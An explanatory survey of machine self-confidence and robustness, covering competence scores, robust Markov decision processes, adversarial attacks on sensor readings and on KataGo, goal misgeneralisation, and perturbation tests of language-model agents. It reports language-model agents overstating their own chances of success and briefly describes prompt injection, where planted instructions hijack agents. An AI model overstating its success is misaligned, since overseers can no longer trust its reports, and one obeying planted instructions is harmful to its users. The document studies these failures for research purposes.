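Competence is how well a machine meets a stated standard on a stated task under stated conditions. Israelsen and colleagues give an example of a claim specific enough to test: their doughnut truck can avoid the motorcycle gang over 80 km with 200 kg of doughnuts at up to 50 km/h, as long as the roadside sensors stay between 0 and 30 °C. The standard depends on who is judging. A dispatcher may want a minimum rate of successful deliveries, while a city official may count complaints and police tickets, and the same truck could satisfy one and not the other. How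 the machine gets its results also matters, because a truck with a poor plan may still arrive if the gang's motorcycles break down.

### Algorithmic assurances

Israelsen and Ahmed use the term "assurance" for any property or behaviour of a machine that can raise or lower a user's trust. An algorithmic assurance is one that designers program in to calibrate that trust. A truthful warning that the machine will probably fail is therefore a good assurance, even though it lowers trust.

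Engineers also use "assurance" to mean evidence that a system meets its design specification, which Israelsen and Ahmed call a hard assurance. Hard assurances help with certification but often mean little to the person using the machine. Soft assurances are meant to influence that person's trust and behaviour. Some change how the machine does its work, while others, such as a display, do not affect its performance.

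A robot can report its own competence without changing how it drives. Competence-aware systems, by contrast, use estimates of their own competence to decide how much to do without a person.

### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, define self-confidence as a machine's perceived ability to achieve its assigned goals, after allowing for uncertainty about the world, its own state, and its own reasoning and execution. "Confidence" here is a computed score and implies no feeling. In an earlier approach by Hutchins and colleagues, experts wrote in by hand how confident the machine should be in each situation. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, or FaMSeC, aims to compute this from the machine's own planning process. It has five factors:

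- **Outcome assessment:** whether the likely results of the policy meet the standard.
- **Solver quality:** how the policy compares with one from a trusted planning algorithm.
- **Model quality:** how well the machine's predictions match what it observes.
- **Alignment with the user's intent:** how well the machine's description of the task captures what the user wants.
- **Past experience:** what earlier attempts at similar tasks, by this machine or others, suggest about the present one.

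For outcome assessment, the machine simulates the task many times with its current policy and records a result $z$ for each run, where higher is better. The evaluator supplies the lowest acceptable result, $z^*$. The method then averages the margins above and below the standard separately, counting a run on the other side as zero:

$$U = E[\max(z - z^*, 0)], \qquad L = E[\max(z^* - z, 0)]$$

In its simplest form, the score is

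$$I_O = \frac{U - L}{U + L}$$

which runs from −1, when every run falls short, to 1, when every run beats the standard.

For the delivery robot, $z$ is the negative of the crossing time in minutes. With a 10-minute deadline, 95% of crossings finish 8 minutes early and 5% finish 52 minutes late, so $U = 0.95 \times 8 = 7.6$ and $L = 0.05 \times 52 = 2.6$, which gives a score of 0.49. A variant of the score uses only the probabilities of meeting and missing the standard, not the margins.

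| | Chance of arriving in time | Score from margins | Score from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, 5-minute deadline | 95% | 0 | 0.90 |
| Detour, 5-minute deadline | 0% | −1 | −1 |
| Crossing, 10-minute deadline | 95% | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Detour, 10-minute deadline | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The zero in the first row shows that the margin score only partly avoids the problem with averages. $U - L$ always equals the average result minus the standard, so the score's sign depends only on whether the average is above or below the standard. Crossing takes exactly 5 minutes on average, which equals the standard, so the score is zero even though 95% of the parcels arrive in time.

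Israelsen and colleagues recommend the probability-based variant for tasks that either succeed or fail. The margin score suits a dispatcher for whom an hour's delay is much worse than a minute's. But it gives the detour −1 for always being one minute late, and would give it the same score if it were always an hour late.

The standard for the doughnut truck was to break even, which meant reaching the destination within ten steps without being caught. Israelsen and colleagues simulated an optimal policy 10,000 times on one road network, and the gang caught the truck slightly more often than not. The score was negative, and a better planner could not have raised the expected return, so a dispatcher who accepted that standard had good reason to cancel the delivery.

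### Comparing a solver with a better one

On larger maps the machine has to approximate, so a poor forecast may reflect too little planning time. Israelsen and colleagues tested a policy from an unfinished calculation on a map where the truck has several escape routes. Every simulated run ended below zero, and the outcome score was −1. The forecast was correct for that policy, but the right response was to allow more computing time, not to cancel the delivery. The machine should therefore report a solver-quality score alongside the outcome score.

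Israelsen and colleagues assess a machine's policy by comparing it with those of a trusted solver, which has more time or memory than the machine has on the road. The optimal policy would be the ideal standard, but a machine that had it would not need to approximate. Engineers run the trusted solver in advance on a sample of tasks and record the total rewards its policies earn in simulation. They then train a surrogate model to predict the average and spread of those rewards from features of the task, such as the number of junctions. On the road, the machine simulates its own policy and compares the rewards with the surrogate's prediction, so it never has to run the trusted solver.

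The comparison uses the Hellinger distance $H$, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If $\mu_c$ is the average reward of the machine's own solver and $\mu_t$ that of the trusted one, the size of the difference is

$$|M| = H \sqrt{\frac{|\mu_c - \mu_t|}{r_H - r_L}}$$

where $r_H$ and $r_L$ are the highest and lowest rewards in the training data. $M$ is positive if the machine's own solver does better. (The paper's formula subtracts the averages the other way round, which would reverse the scale it describes.) A last step converts $M$ to a score between 0 and 2, where 1 means that the two solvers are equally good.

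The square root corrects for scale. Suppose one solver reliably earns 1 point and the other reliably earns 2. Their reward distributions hardly overlap, so $H$ is close to 1. But if rewards range from −1,000 to 1,000, a one-point difference is trivial, and the square root reduces $M$ to about 0.02.

Israelsen and colleagues applied the score to planners that looked different numbers of moves ahead. On a map with 13 junctions, planners that looked 6 to 10 moves ahead were about as good as the trusted one, which looked 9 ahead. On a map with 45 junctions, the trusted planner looked 25 moves ahead, and only those looking 22 or 28 ahead came close. A planner that looked one move ahead scored 0.83 there, and those looking 4 to 19 ahead did worse. The suggested reason is that they predicted enough danger to make them loiter, which lost them points. Looking further ahead is therefore not always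 better, and a planner's adequacy may depend on the map.

This score compares the machine with the trusted solver, so if the solver handles a particular map badly, a score of 1 means only that the machine handles it equally badly.

### The factors without a formula

Israelsen and colleagues calculated outcome assessment and solver quality, and later work added a usable measure of model quality. No one has yet calculated past experience or alignment with the user's intent.

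Alignment depends on whether the rewards rank outcomes as the user would and whether the machine's description of the task includes everything that matters. Existing methods for inferring people's preferences from their behaviour could help with the first, but Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique for the second. For example, if a customer needs a cake kept upright but the robot's states and rewards cover only position and time, the robot could score a perfect 1 on outcomes even if the cake spilled.

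A machine's past experience could include that of other machines. If high fuel prices lead the gang to wait in ambush instead of giving chase, one truck's capture should lower the next truck's score. This requires a rule for how much one delivery's outcome should affect the score for another, which the framework doesn't yet have.

There is no settled way to combine the factors either. Israelsen and colleagues suggest reporting the scores side by side or taking the lowest. Both seem safer than an average, in which four good scores could hide a bad one.

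### Estimating again during the task

An estimate made at the depot can be out of date by the time the robot reaches the road. Repeating the simulations at every step would keep it current but take a lot of computing. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) use a lightweight check to decide when a new estimate is worth making.

The check relies on the surprise index, which is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed, so a lower value means greater surprise. *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making* (2023) presents it as a way to detect when a model explains the evidence poorly. Suppose the robot's simulations predict its position along the road at a given moment as a normal distribution with a mean of 10 metres and a standard deviation of half a metre. If the robot is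 actually at 11 metres, the index is about 0.05, because positions at least that far from the mean have a total probability of about 5%.

Before the task, the robot runs its simulations, reports an outcome score and stores the predicted states for each moment. During the task, it compares each observation with the stored prediction to compute an index for each variable it monitors. If the lowest index falls below a threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its present state, using whatever it has learned about the surroundings, and reports a new score.

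Conlon and colleagues tested this in a simulated delivery task on a 50-by-50 grid. Craters could break the robot, and patches of dust made its movements erratic. The robot headed for whichever of three destinations had the highest score. Each condition had 100 attempts and a threshold of 0.05. When the obstacles stayed still, a single estimate at the start worked as well as event-triggered estimates, and both beat a random choice of destination. When the obstacles moved after ten steps, the event-triggered version made significantly more deliveries than either alternative. Its scores also rose when obstacles disappeared, so the method can detect when a task becomes easier as well as harder.

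Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, turned the surprise index into FaMSeC's model-quality factor and tested it on a real wheeled robot. The robot made 20 drives of about 4 metres under each of three conditions. Average model quality was 0.91 when the robot had accurate information about sandbags in its path, 0.60 when the sandbags were unexpected, and 0.26 when a cardboard box unexpectedly blocked the way. In simulation, the averages were 0.88, 0.16 and 0.08, respectively.

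If the predicted distribution of a variable were exactly right, its index would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. So averages around 0.9 suggest that the predictions were much vaguer than they needed to be. Vague predictions prevent false alarms but can also hide small changes.

The 2024 experiments also show why the robot should not reassess constantly. Checking for surprise took 0.003 seconds, while a new outcome estimate took 46 seconds because it required ten runs of a detailed simulator. Across seven thresholds, more sensitive triggers produced scores closer to what the same simulator would have estimated at every step, but used more computing time. This comparison tested whether the trigger fired at the right times, but not whether the estimates matched the robot's real success rate.

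### Telling the operator

A robot's accurate estimate of its own proficiency does not help a team if the operator misunderstands it. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* therefore proposes separate measures for the robot's self-assessment, its communication of that assessment to the person, and the person's understanding of it.

Israelsen and colleagues describe a study in which 255 people, recruited online, supervised the doughnut truck. For each map, they authorised or cancelled the delivery. Their pay rose with successful deliveries, fell sharply when they authorised a run that ended in capture, and fell slightly when they cancelled. Some participants received outcome scores, some received solver-quality scores, and some received both, all translated into words. A control group received neither. The group that received both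 performed significantly better than the others and reported slightly higher trust. A small rise in trust seems appropriate, since the task was difficult and the truck often failed.

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 online participants guided a simulated robot past craters and debris, and could switch at any time between driving it themselves and letting it drive. They began each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 for failing, 3 for giving up and 0.1 for each manual move, so they had a reason to use the automatic mode when it was safe.

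Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence of reaching the goal as "very bad", "bad", "fair", "good" or "very good". The report came from 100 simulations for some participants and was random for others. Separately, the robot followed its policy for some participants and moved at random about half the time for others. Everyone also did some tasks without reports.

Reports based on simulation significantly reduced failures compared with no report. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 (on a scale from 0 to 1), but their test result for 904 tasks implies about 0.15. The test also appears to treat tasks by the same person as independent, so the result may be less certain than reported. People gave up on more tasks when they had a report, which can be the right decision when a map offers little chance of success.

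The effect on trust was weaker. Ratings of the robot's capability and reliability rose slightly with simulation-based reports, but neither increase was statistically significant. The robot's driving mattered far more, with people who had the better driver giving ratings about one standard deviation higher. A related paper by Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly*, found that reports increased trust, improved performance and informed people's choice of when to let the robot drive.

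People drove more themselves after "bad" or "very bad" reports and left more to the robot after better ones. However, they tended to follow the reports even when these were random. An operator who has never seen the map has little other information, so a robot's poor self-assessment can influence decisions as much as a good one would, and lead people to make the wrong choice.

The 2024 project also included ten runs with a human supervisor. When a box blocked its path, the robot stopped, ran new simulations and reported very bad confidence. The supervisor drove it around the box and handed back control. The robot reran its simulations and reported very good confidence, and the supervisor let it drive the rest of the way by itself. The supervisor was Conlon, the paper's first author, so the runs show that the system works as designed but don't show how other operators would use it.

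### Confidence from a wrong model

These simulations rely on the machine's model of the world. Suppose the delivery robot's model gives a 5% chance of getting stuck, but ice has raised the real chance to 30%. After 10,000 simulated crossings, the robot will estimate its chance of success at very close to 95%, when the real chance is 70%. Running more simulations will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error.

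Comparing predictions with real results reveals the error. Israelsen and colleagues suggest the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A robot that predicts 95% and succeeds 95% of the time has an expected score of about 0.05. On the icy road, the same prediction scores 0.27, while a prediction of 70% would score 0.21. A lower score means better predictions but not greater competence, since a robot that always gets stuck and always predicts a 0% chance of success would score a perfect 0.

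Gathering this evidence can require repeated failures. One failure is unremarkable if the risk is 5%. Two failures in five crossings would be good evidence that the model is wrong, since they would happen only about 2% of the time at that risk, but by then two parcels are stranded. The surprise index can give an earlier warning if the robot monitors the right things. In the 2023 simulations, the robot monitored craters and dust up to ten squares away and could change course before reaching them. A robot that monitors only its own position won't detect ice until its wheels slip. Israelsen and colleagues accept that a machine can detect only what its designers made it look for.

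Another approach is to train a second model that learns from the errors in a robot's self-assessment and corrects its estimates, as Cao, Crandall and Goodrich do in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*. On a simulated navigation task and a manipulation task with a robot arm, the second model calibrated the estimates as well as standard methods did. It also separated successes from failures very well, even where the original estimates were much worse at this. The second model still depends on the conditions in its training data, so it may miss kinds of failure that never occurred there.

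### Language models that predict their own success

A software agent built on a language model usually has no simulator of the website or code it is about to change, so it cannot calculate an outcome score as the truck does. The simplest substitute is to ask the model to estimate its probability of success.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most predicted their successes better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would complete, though Anthropic's Claude models were an exception. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed, and models that reason at length did no better than others. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances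 of success, so their poor decisions came from overconfident estimates. Showing models their earlier failures helped only some of them.

Judging finished work isn't necessarily easier. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents assessed tasks they had completed. In the worst case, an agent based on Google's Gemini estimated its success rate at 77% when it was actually 22%. Prompting agents to look for faults reduced their overconfidence but did not eliminate it.

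Training can make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method in which an agent attempts each task several times, states its confidence at every step, and receives a reward for confidence that matches the attempt's final outcome. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, this training reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 42 percentage points to under 12, with no loss in task performance. It also improved results when the agent proceeded only if its confidence was high enough.

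Most of the improvement came from identifying difficult tasks. The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, but was less able to distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task. Suppose it completes 90% of its attempts at one task and 10% at another. Reporting 90% confidence on the first and 10% on the second would be perfectly calibrated and would help a person decide which task to delegate, but it would not warn them when an attempt at the first task was about to fail.

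## Robustness to a changed, misdescribed or hostile environment

A delivery robot that predicts its own failures well may still fail often once the road ices over. Calling a machine robust means little without specifying which changes it can withstand, because it can cope with one kind and fail badly under another. Ice changes the robot's chance of getting stuck. Dirt on the camera gives the robot a wrong picture of an unchanged road. A passer-by who wants to trap the robot will look for whatever it handles worst. And if every customer in the training runs lived at the end of a street, the robot may drive smoothly past a customer who lives halfway along.

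### When the probabilities are wrong

An ordinary Markov decision process has one set of transition probabilities. A robust one has an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, which contains every set of probabilities that the designer considers plausible. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines the problem as finding the policy with the best worst-case return:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi, P)$$

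Here $R(\pi, P)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ if the true probabilities are $P$. The formula treats the environment as an opponent, conventionally called Nature, that picks the worst probabilities in the set for the policy the machine has chosen.

Suppose the delivery robot's chance of getting stuck on a dry road is estimated at 5% but could be as high as 10%. An ordinary policy is based on the best estimate, so the robot crosses, because 5% is below the break-even risk of about 6.7%. A robust policy is based on the highest plausible risk. At 10%, crossing takes 8 minutes on average and the detour takes 6, so the robot takes the detour. This adds a minute per trip if the risk is really 5% but saves two if it is 10%.

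The set can come from data. If the robot got stuck on 5 of 100 recorded crossings, a 95% confidence interval for the risk extends to about 11%, and the robust policy takes the detour. If it got stuck on 50 of 1,000, the interval ends at about 6.5%, and the robust policy crosses. Grand-Clément shows that if the set has a 95% chance of containing the true probabilities, the policy has at least a 95% chance of achieving the worst-case return calculated for it. However, a robot that always takes the detour records no crossings, so its uncertainty about the road never shrinks.

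Solving the problem usually depends on an assumption called rectangularity. An uncertainty set is $s$-rectangular if Nature can choose the probabilities for each state without regard to its choices in other states. It is $(s,a)$-rectangular if Nature can also choose separately for each action. The machine can then find the worst case one step at a time, and the Bellman equation needs only one extra term:

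$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s') \Big]$$

Grand-Clément shows that without rectangularity, even calculating the worst case for a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means roughly that no known algorithm does it quickly for every large problem. The best policy may also need a memory. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the machine isn't told which is which. A policy without memory can do no better than choose at random every time, while one with memory can choose at random once and use the result to choose correctly from then on.

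### The charge of excessive caution

Rectangularity lets Nature combine misfortunes that would never coincide, and *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) calls rectangular sets "quite conservative" for this reason. For example, roadworks on one street may push traffic onto another, so that either street can be dangerous but never both. A rectangular set that allows for each danger must also include the case where both streets are dangerous. The paper's alternative is a model in which all the probabilities depend on a few shared factors, such as traffic.

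Another way to make the set smaller is to limit how much can go wrong at once, as *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) does. Suppose a trip has ten crossings, each with a 10% risk if icy and 5% if not, which works out to 8 minutes per icy crossing and 5 for each of the others. A rectangular set allows all ten to be icy, so the worst case for crossing is 80 minutes, compared with 60 for the detours. If records show that no more than three are ever icy on the same day, the worst case falls to $3 \times 8 + 7 \times 5 = 59$ minutes, and the robot should cross. If four could be icy, it would be 62 minutes, and the robot should take the detours.

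A dispatcher may also know roughly how often ice occurs. Distributionally robust models use this knowledge by guarding against the worst of several probability distributions over conditions, instead of the worst condition. If the chance of ice on a given day is between 10% and 25%, crossing takes at most $0.75 \times 5 + 0.25 \times 8 = 5.75$ minutes on average, and the robot should again cross.

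Risk-sensitive criteria address a different problem: bad luck under known probabilities. One such criterion averages only the worst share of outcomes. If the risk is known to be 5%, the robot gets stuck in one in ten of the worst half of crossings, so that half takes 8 minutes on average. This matches the figure for a 10% risk because, for a single decision, looking only at the worst half of outcomes is equivalent to letting Nature double the probability of any outcome. The designer can adjust the share. The robot would cross only if the average covered more than the worst 75% of outcomes, so this criterion can be more or less cautious than the robust model.

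All these methods reduce needless caution only if the extra knowledge is right. They also protect only against the possibilities the designer put in the set. For example, allowing the probability of getting stuck to range from 5% to 10% does not protect a robot if its footbridge has closed.

### When the observations are wrong

A sensor error leaves the world unchanged but can lead to a bad action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from an inaccurate position reading and hits a wall. In the paper's state-adversarial Markov decision process, an adversary replaces the machine's observation of the true state $s$ with one from a set of permitted distortions of $s$. The next state still depends on the true state. This model assumes the most harmful permitted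 error, whereas a partially observable model would assign probabilities to sensor errors.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss of return is at most a constant times the largest change in the machine's action probabilities that a permitted distortion can cause. A machine that acts almost the same way on slightly different readings is therefore safe from small errors. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is almost 20,000 times the largest possible one-step reward, while no return can exceed 100 times that reward, so the theorem is more useful as a reason for a training method than as a guarantee.

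During training, the method penalizes changes in action under permitted distortions. Zhang and colleagues tested it on simulated walking robots, with five kinds of attack on the sensor readings. The table shows average scores without an attack and under whichever attack did the most damage.

| Simulated robot | Standard training, no attack | Standard training, worst attack | Robust training, no attack | Robust training, worst attack |
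|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |
| Two-legged walker | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| One-legged hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |

Robust training helped in every case and did not reduce scores in normal conditions, but the hopper still lost 60% of its score under attack. In the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a standard program's score fell from 21 to −21 when each pixel could change by one brightness level out of 255. The robustly trained program still scored 21.

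A simpler remedy, training on attacked observations, made the results worse. A humanoid attacked in half of its training steps scored only 234 even when it was not under attack. Under one of the weaker attacks, the standard humanoid scored 5,495, slightly more than with no attack, so a researcher who tried only that attack would have called it robust. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) therefore alternates between training the attacker and training the policy.

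### Opponents who look for weaknesses

A Go program that plays far better than people can still lose to an opponent trained to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo was vulnerable even though, like other leading programs, it had learned through self-play (playing against copies of itself) and so had faced an opponent trying to beat it in every training game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

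The attacker was not a strong player, and amateurs could beat it. It won by leading KataGo into positions with ring-shaped groups of stones, whose safety KataGo misjudged. Other leading programs had the same weakness, and human experts learned to exploit it without a computer's help. Self-play had removed the weaknesses that a copy of KataGo would find, and a copy of KataGo had no reason to play this way. (A human teammate whose style differs from that of the training partners causes a related problem without any hostile intent.)

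Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences. The first was already in use: KataGo's developer had added examples of the dangerous positions to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. Each defended program then faced an attacker trained against it, with 65,536 positions of search per move. The attackers won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, 42% against the program from the nine rounds, and 78% against the vision transformer.

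The first two defences did make attacks harder. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computation, won 81% of games against the program from the nine rounds when that program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The defended programs were also good at resisting attacks they had already encountered. However, most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, which a novice can learn to avoid from a short explanation, and the programs did not generalise from one variation to the next. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so a developer who wants to train against a wide range of attacks has to spend most of the computation on finding them.

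Tseng and colleagues suggested training against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of one program. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this idea in a different two-player game. A policy trained without an opponent was easier to exploit than almost all the policies from two-player training methods, which included the population methods League and PSRO. But for every policy, an attacker trained against it eventually won more than half of its games. Training against opponents can make attacks harder, but these results give no reason to think it makes them impossible.

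### Competence in pursuit of the wrong goal

Besides doing its job badly, as in the cases so far, a machine can competently pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the character still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

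Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where the program keeps its abilities in a new setting but acts as though the reward were for something else. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the character would fall into a pit or get stuck. The reward was correct throughout, but "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not distinguish between them. A dispatcher who watched the program in those levels could not tell which goal it was pursuing, and a self-assessment based on simulating those levels would not show this either.

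More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the program to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) instead used a program that kept learning in the new levels without any information about rewards there, and reports that it generalised to the right goal. Varied training requires someone to know what to vary, and the coin's position is an obvious candidate only in hindsight.

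In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that finds the informative levels automatically. In one of their games, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in one level out of 1,000 and each level is worth at most 1 point, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 points per level on average, too little for ordinary training to correct reliably. Across three such games, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be informative in two games and 1% in the third.

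Their remedy selects training levels by regret, the gap between what the policy earns in a level and what the best possible policy would earn there. The mouse that runs to the corner has high regret precisely in the levels where the cheese is somewhere else, so those levels come up more often until the policy changes. Maximising the worst-case return, as in a robust Markov decision process, does not have the same effect. If walls surround the cheese in one maze, every policy scores zero there, so the worst case gives no reason to prefer one policy to another. Regret in that maze is also zero, so regret-based training moves on to mazes where the policy could do better.

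Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that nearly minimises worst-case regret cannot misgeneralise badly within the range of levels considered. The strongest version of their method worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was informative, but it used a separate algorithm to calculate the best possible score in each maze, which would not be available for most real tasks. When the method had to estimate the best score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game. It also needs a simulator that can produce the informative situations and a reward that is correct in them.

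### Software agents when tools and instructions change

Agents built on language models can face all of these problems in one task. A website may change its layout, a tool may return false data, and a stranger may plant instructions on a page that the agent reads. Tests from 2026 suggest that agents cope much better with obvious faults than with plausible errors.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that most models recovered from tool errors, timeouts and malformed responses. But rewording the instructions, which should make no difference, markedly reduced several models' performance on one of two benchmarks. The tests did not yet include changes such as a new version of a tool's interface. In *ReliabilityBench* (2026), moderate changes to the tasks reduced agents' success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) found sharp drops in performance among agents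 with high success rates in normal conditions, and corrupted tool outputs caused the largest drops. Its tasks had only one step, so the figures don't include any harm a false output might cause in later steps.

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on longer tasks, 25 from a benchmark of professional work in banking, consulting and law, and 25 from a benchmark that requires many software tools. For each task, they altered the user's request, the written procedures, the record of earlier work or the description of a tool by removing something necessary, adding something irrelevant or inserting something false. They checked that a model could still solve the altered task, if necessary by asking the user. The models' average score fell by 21.8% on the professional tasks and 26.4% on the tool tasks.

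| Model | Professional tasks, unaltered | Professional tasks, altered | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score of all ten models on the unaltered tasks but lost nearly half of it on the altered ones. Kimi-K3 had the smallest relative loss, but GPT-5.6 Sol would still serve a user better because it scored twice as high on the altered tasks. A small relative loss is therefore of little use if the original score is low. More capable models tended to lose less, but the relationship was weak and not statistically significant. Models that held up well on one benchmark did not reliably do so on the other. Each benchmark had only 25 tasks, too few for small differences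 between models to be meaningful.

Altering a tool's description reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. An agent that calls a missing tool gets an error message, but one that relies on a false description gets a normal-looking result. Xu and colleagues also read 30 failures by DeepSeek-V4-Flash on tasks it had completed in their original form. The model rarely checked the altered information and often carried it forward into later steps. A supervisor who watches for error messages would also miss these failures.

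In prompt injection, a hostile opponent plants instructions for an agent to follow. Developers commonly collect large numbers of these attacks and train their agents to resist them. However, Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection may mostly repeat the same attack. Similarly, training the Go programs against known attacks gave them little protection against new variations. The number of attacks an agent has resisted is therefore weak evidence of its robustness unless the attacks differ from one another.

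## Robustness to an unfamiliar human partner

An attacker has to search for the weaknesses of a Go program trained through self-play, but in a cooperative task an ordinary teammate can expose the same kind of weakness without trying. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows why with two small games. In the competitive game, the machine assumes its opponent will play well and picks the move that guarantees at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, it makes the same assumption about its partner and picks the move that can earn the team 8 points. If the partner blunders, the team gets 1, the worst possible result.

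### Private conventions

Cooperation can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. Two machines that train together can settle on arbitrary signals that work for both of them. Carroll and colleagues mention machines that learned a convention in the card game Hanabi that no person would immediately understand: the hint "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner's newest card was safe to play.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers without communicating. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point if both players pick the same one, the tenth is worth 0.9, and a mismatch scores nothing. A machine that trains with a copy of itself, known as self-play, will settle on one of the 1-point levers, since the copy always matches its choice. A second machine, trained separately, will probably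 settle on a different one. Their expected score is $1/9$, or about 0.11 points. Two strangers should both pick the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out, but machines trained by self-play avoid it because it is worth less.

A machine's self-play score is its average result with a copy of itself, and its cross-play score is its average result with partners it did not train with. In this game, the scores are 1 and 0.11, respectively. Zero-shot coordination means working well with a new partner from the start, with no chance to agree on conventions or learn the partner's habits. In Hu and colleagues' version, the designers of two machines may agree on a training method but not on the strategies it produces.

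The gap between the two scores can be very large. Hanabi has a maximum score of 25, and *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that learning machines from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero when they played together.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, trains a policy to work with a relabelled version of itself:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[\,J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\,\big]$$

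Here $J$ is the expected return of the two players' policies, and $\phi$ randomly swaps things that are interchangeable under the rules, which in Hanabi are the colours. If one player's red is the other's blue, a signal that depends on a particular colour stops working, so training favours strategies that don't need such signals. Hu and colleagues also tried an extra training task in which the machine predicts whether its own cards are playable.

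| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical and would give a designer no warning of the differences in cross-play.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play program, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a self-play program, averaging 9.15. Three wrong plays end a game early, which happened in 45% of games with the other-play program and 85% with the self-play program. Yet the self-play program had scored 20.99 with programs that differed from it only in the random starting point of their training. A good cross-play score with such similar programs is therefore weak evidence that a machine will work well with people.

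Other-play also needs someone to specify which parts of the task are interchangeable. Even then, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that several strategies can tie for the best other-play score and still be incompatible, so two separately trained machines may pick different ones. A tie-breaking rule solves this mathematically, but zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without such arbitrary rules. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the zero-shot coordination problem needs a better definition.

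### Training with a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues took a more direct approach by training the machine with an imitation of a person. They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. In some kitchens the cooks easily get in each other's way, and in one neither can deliver a soup alone.

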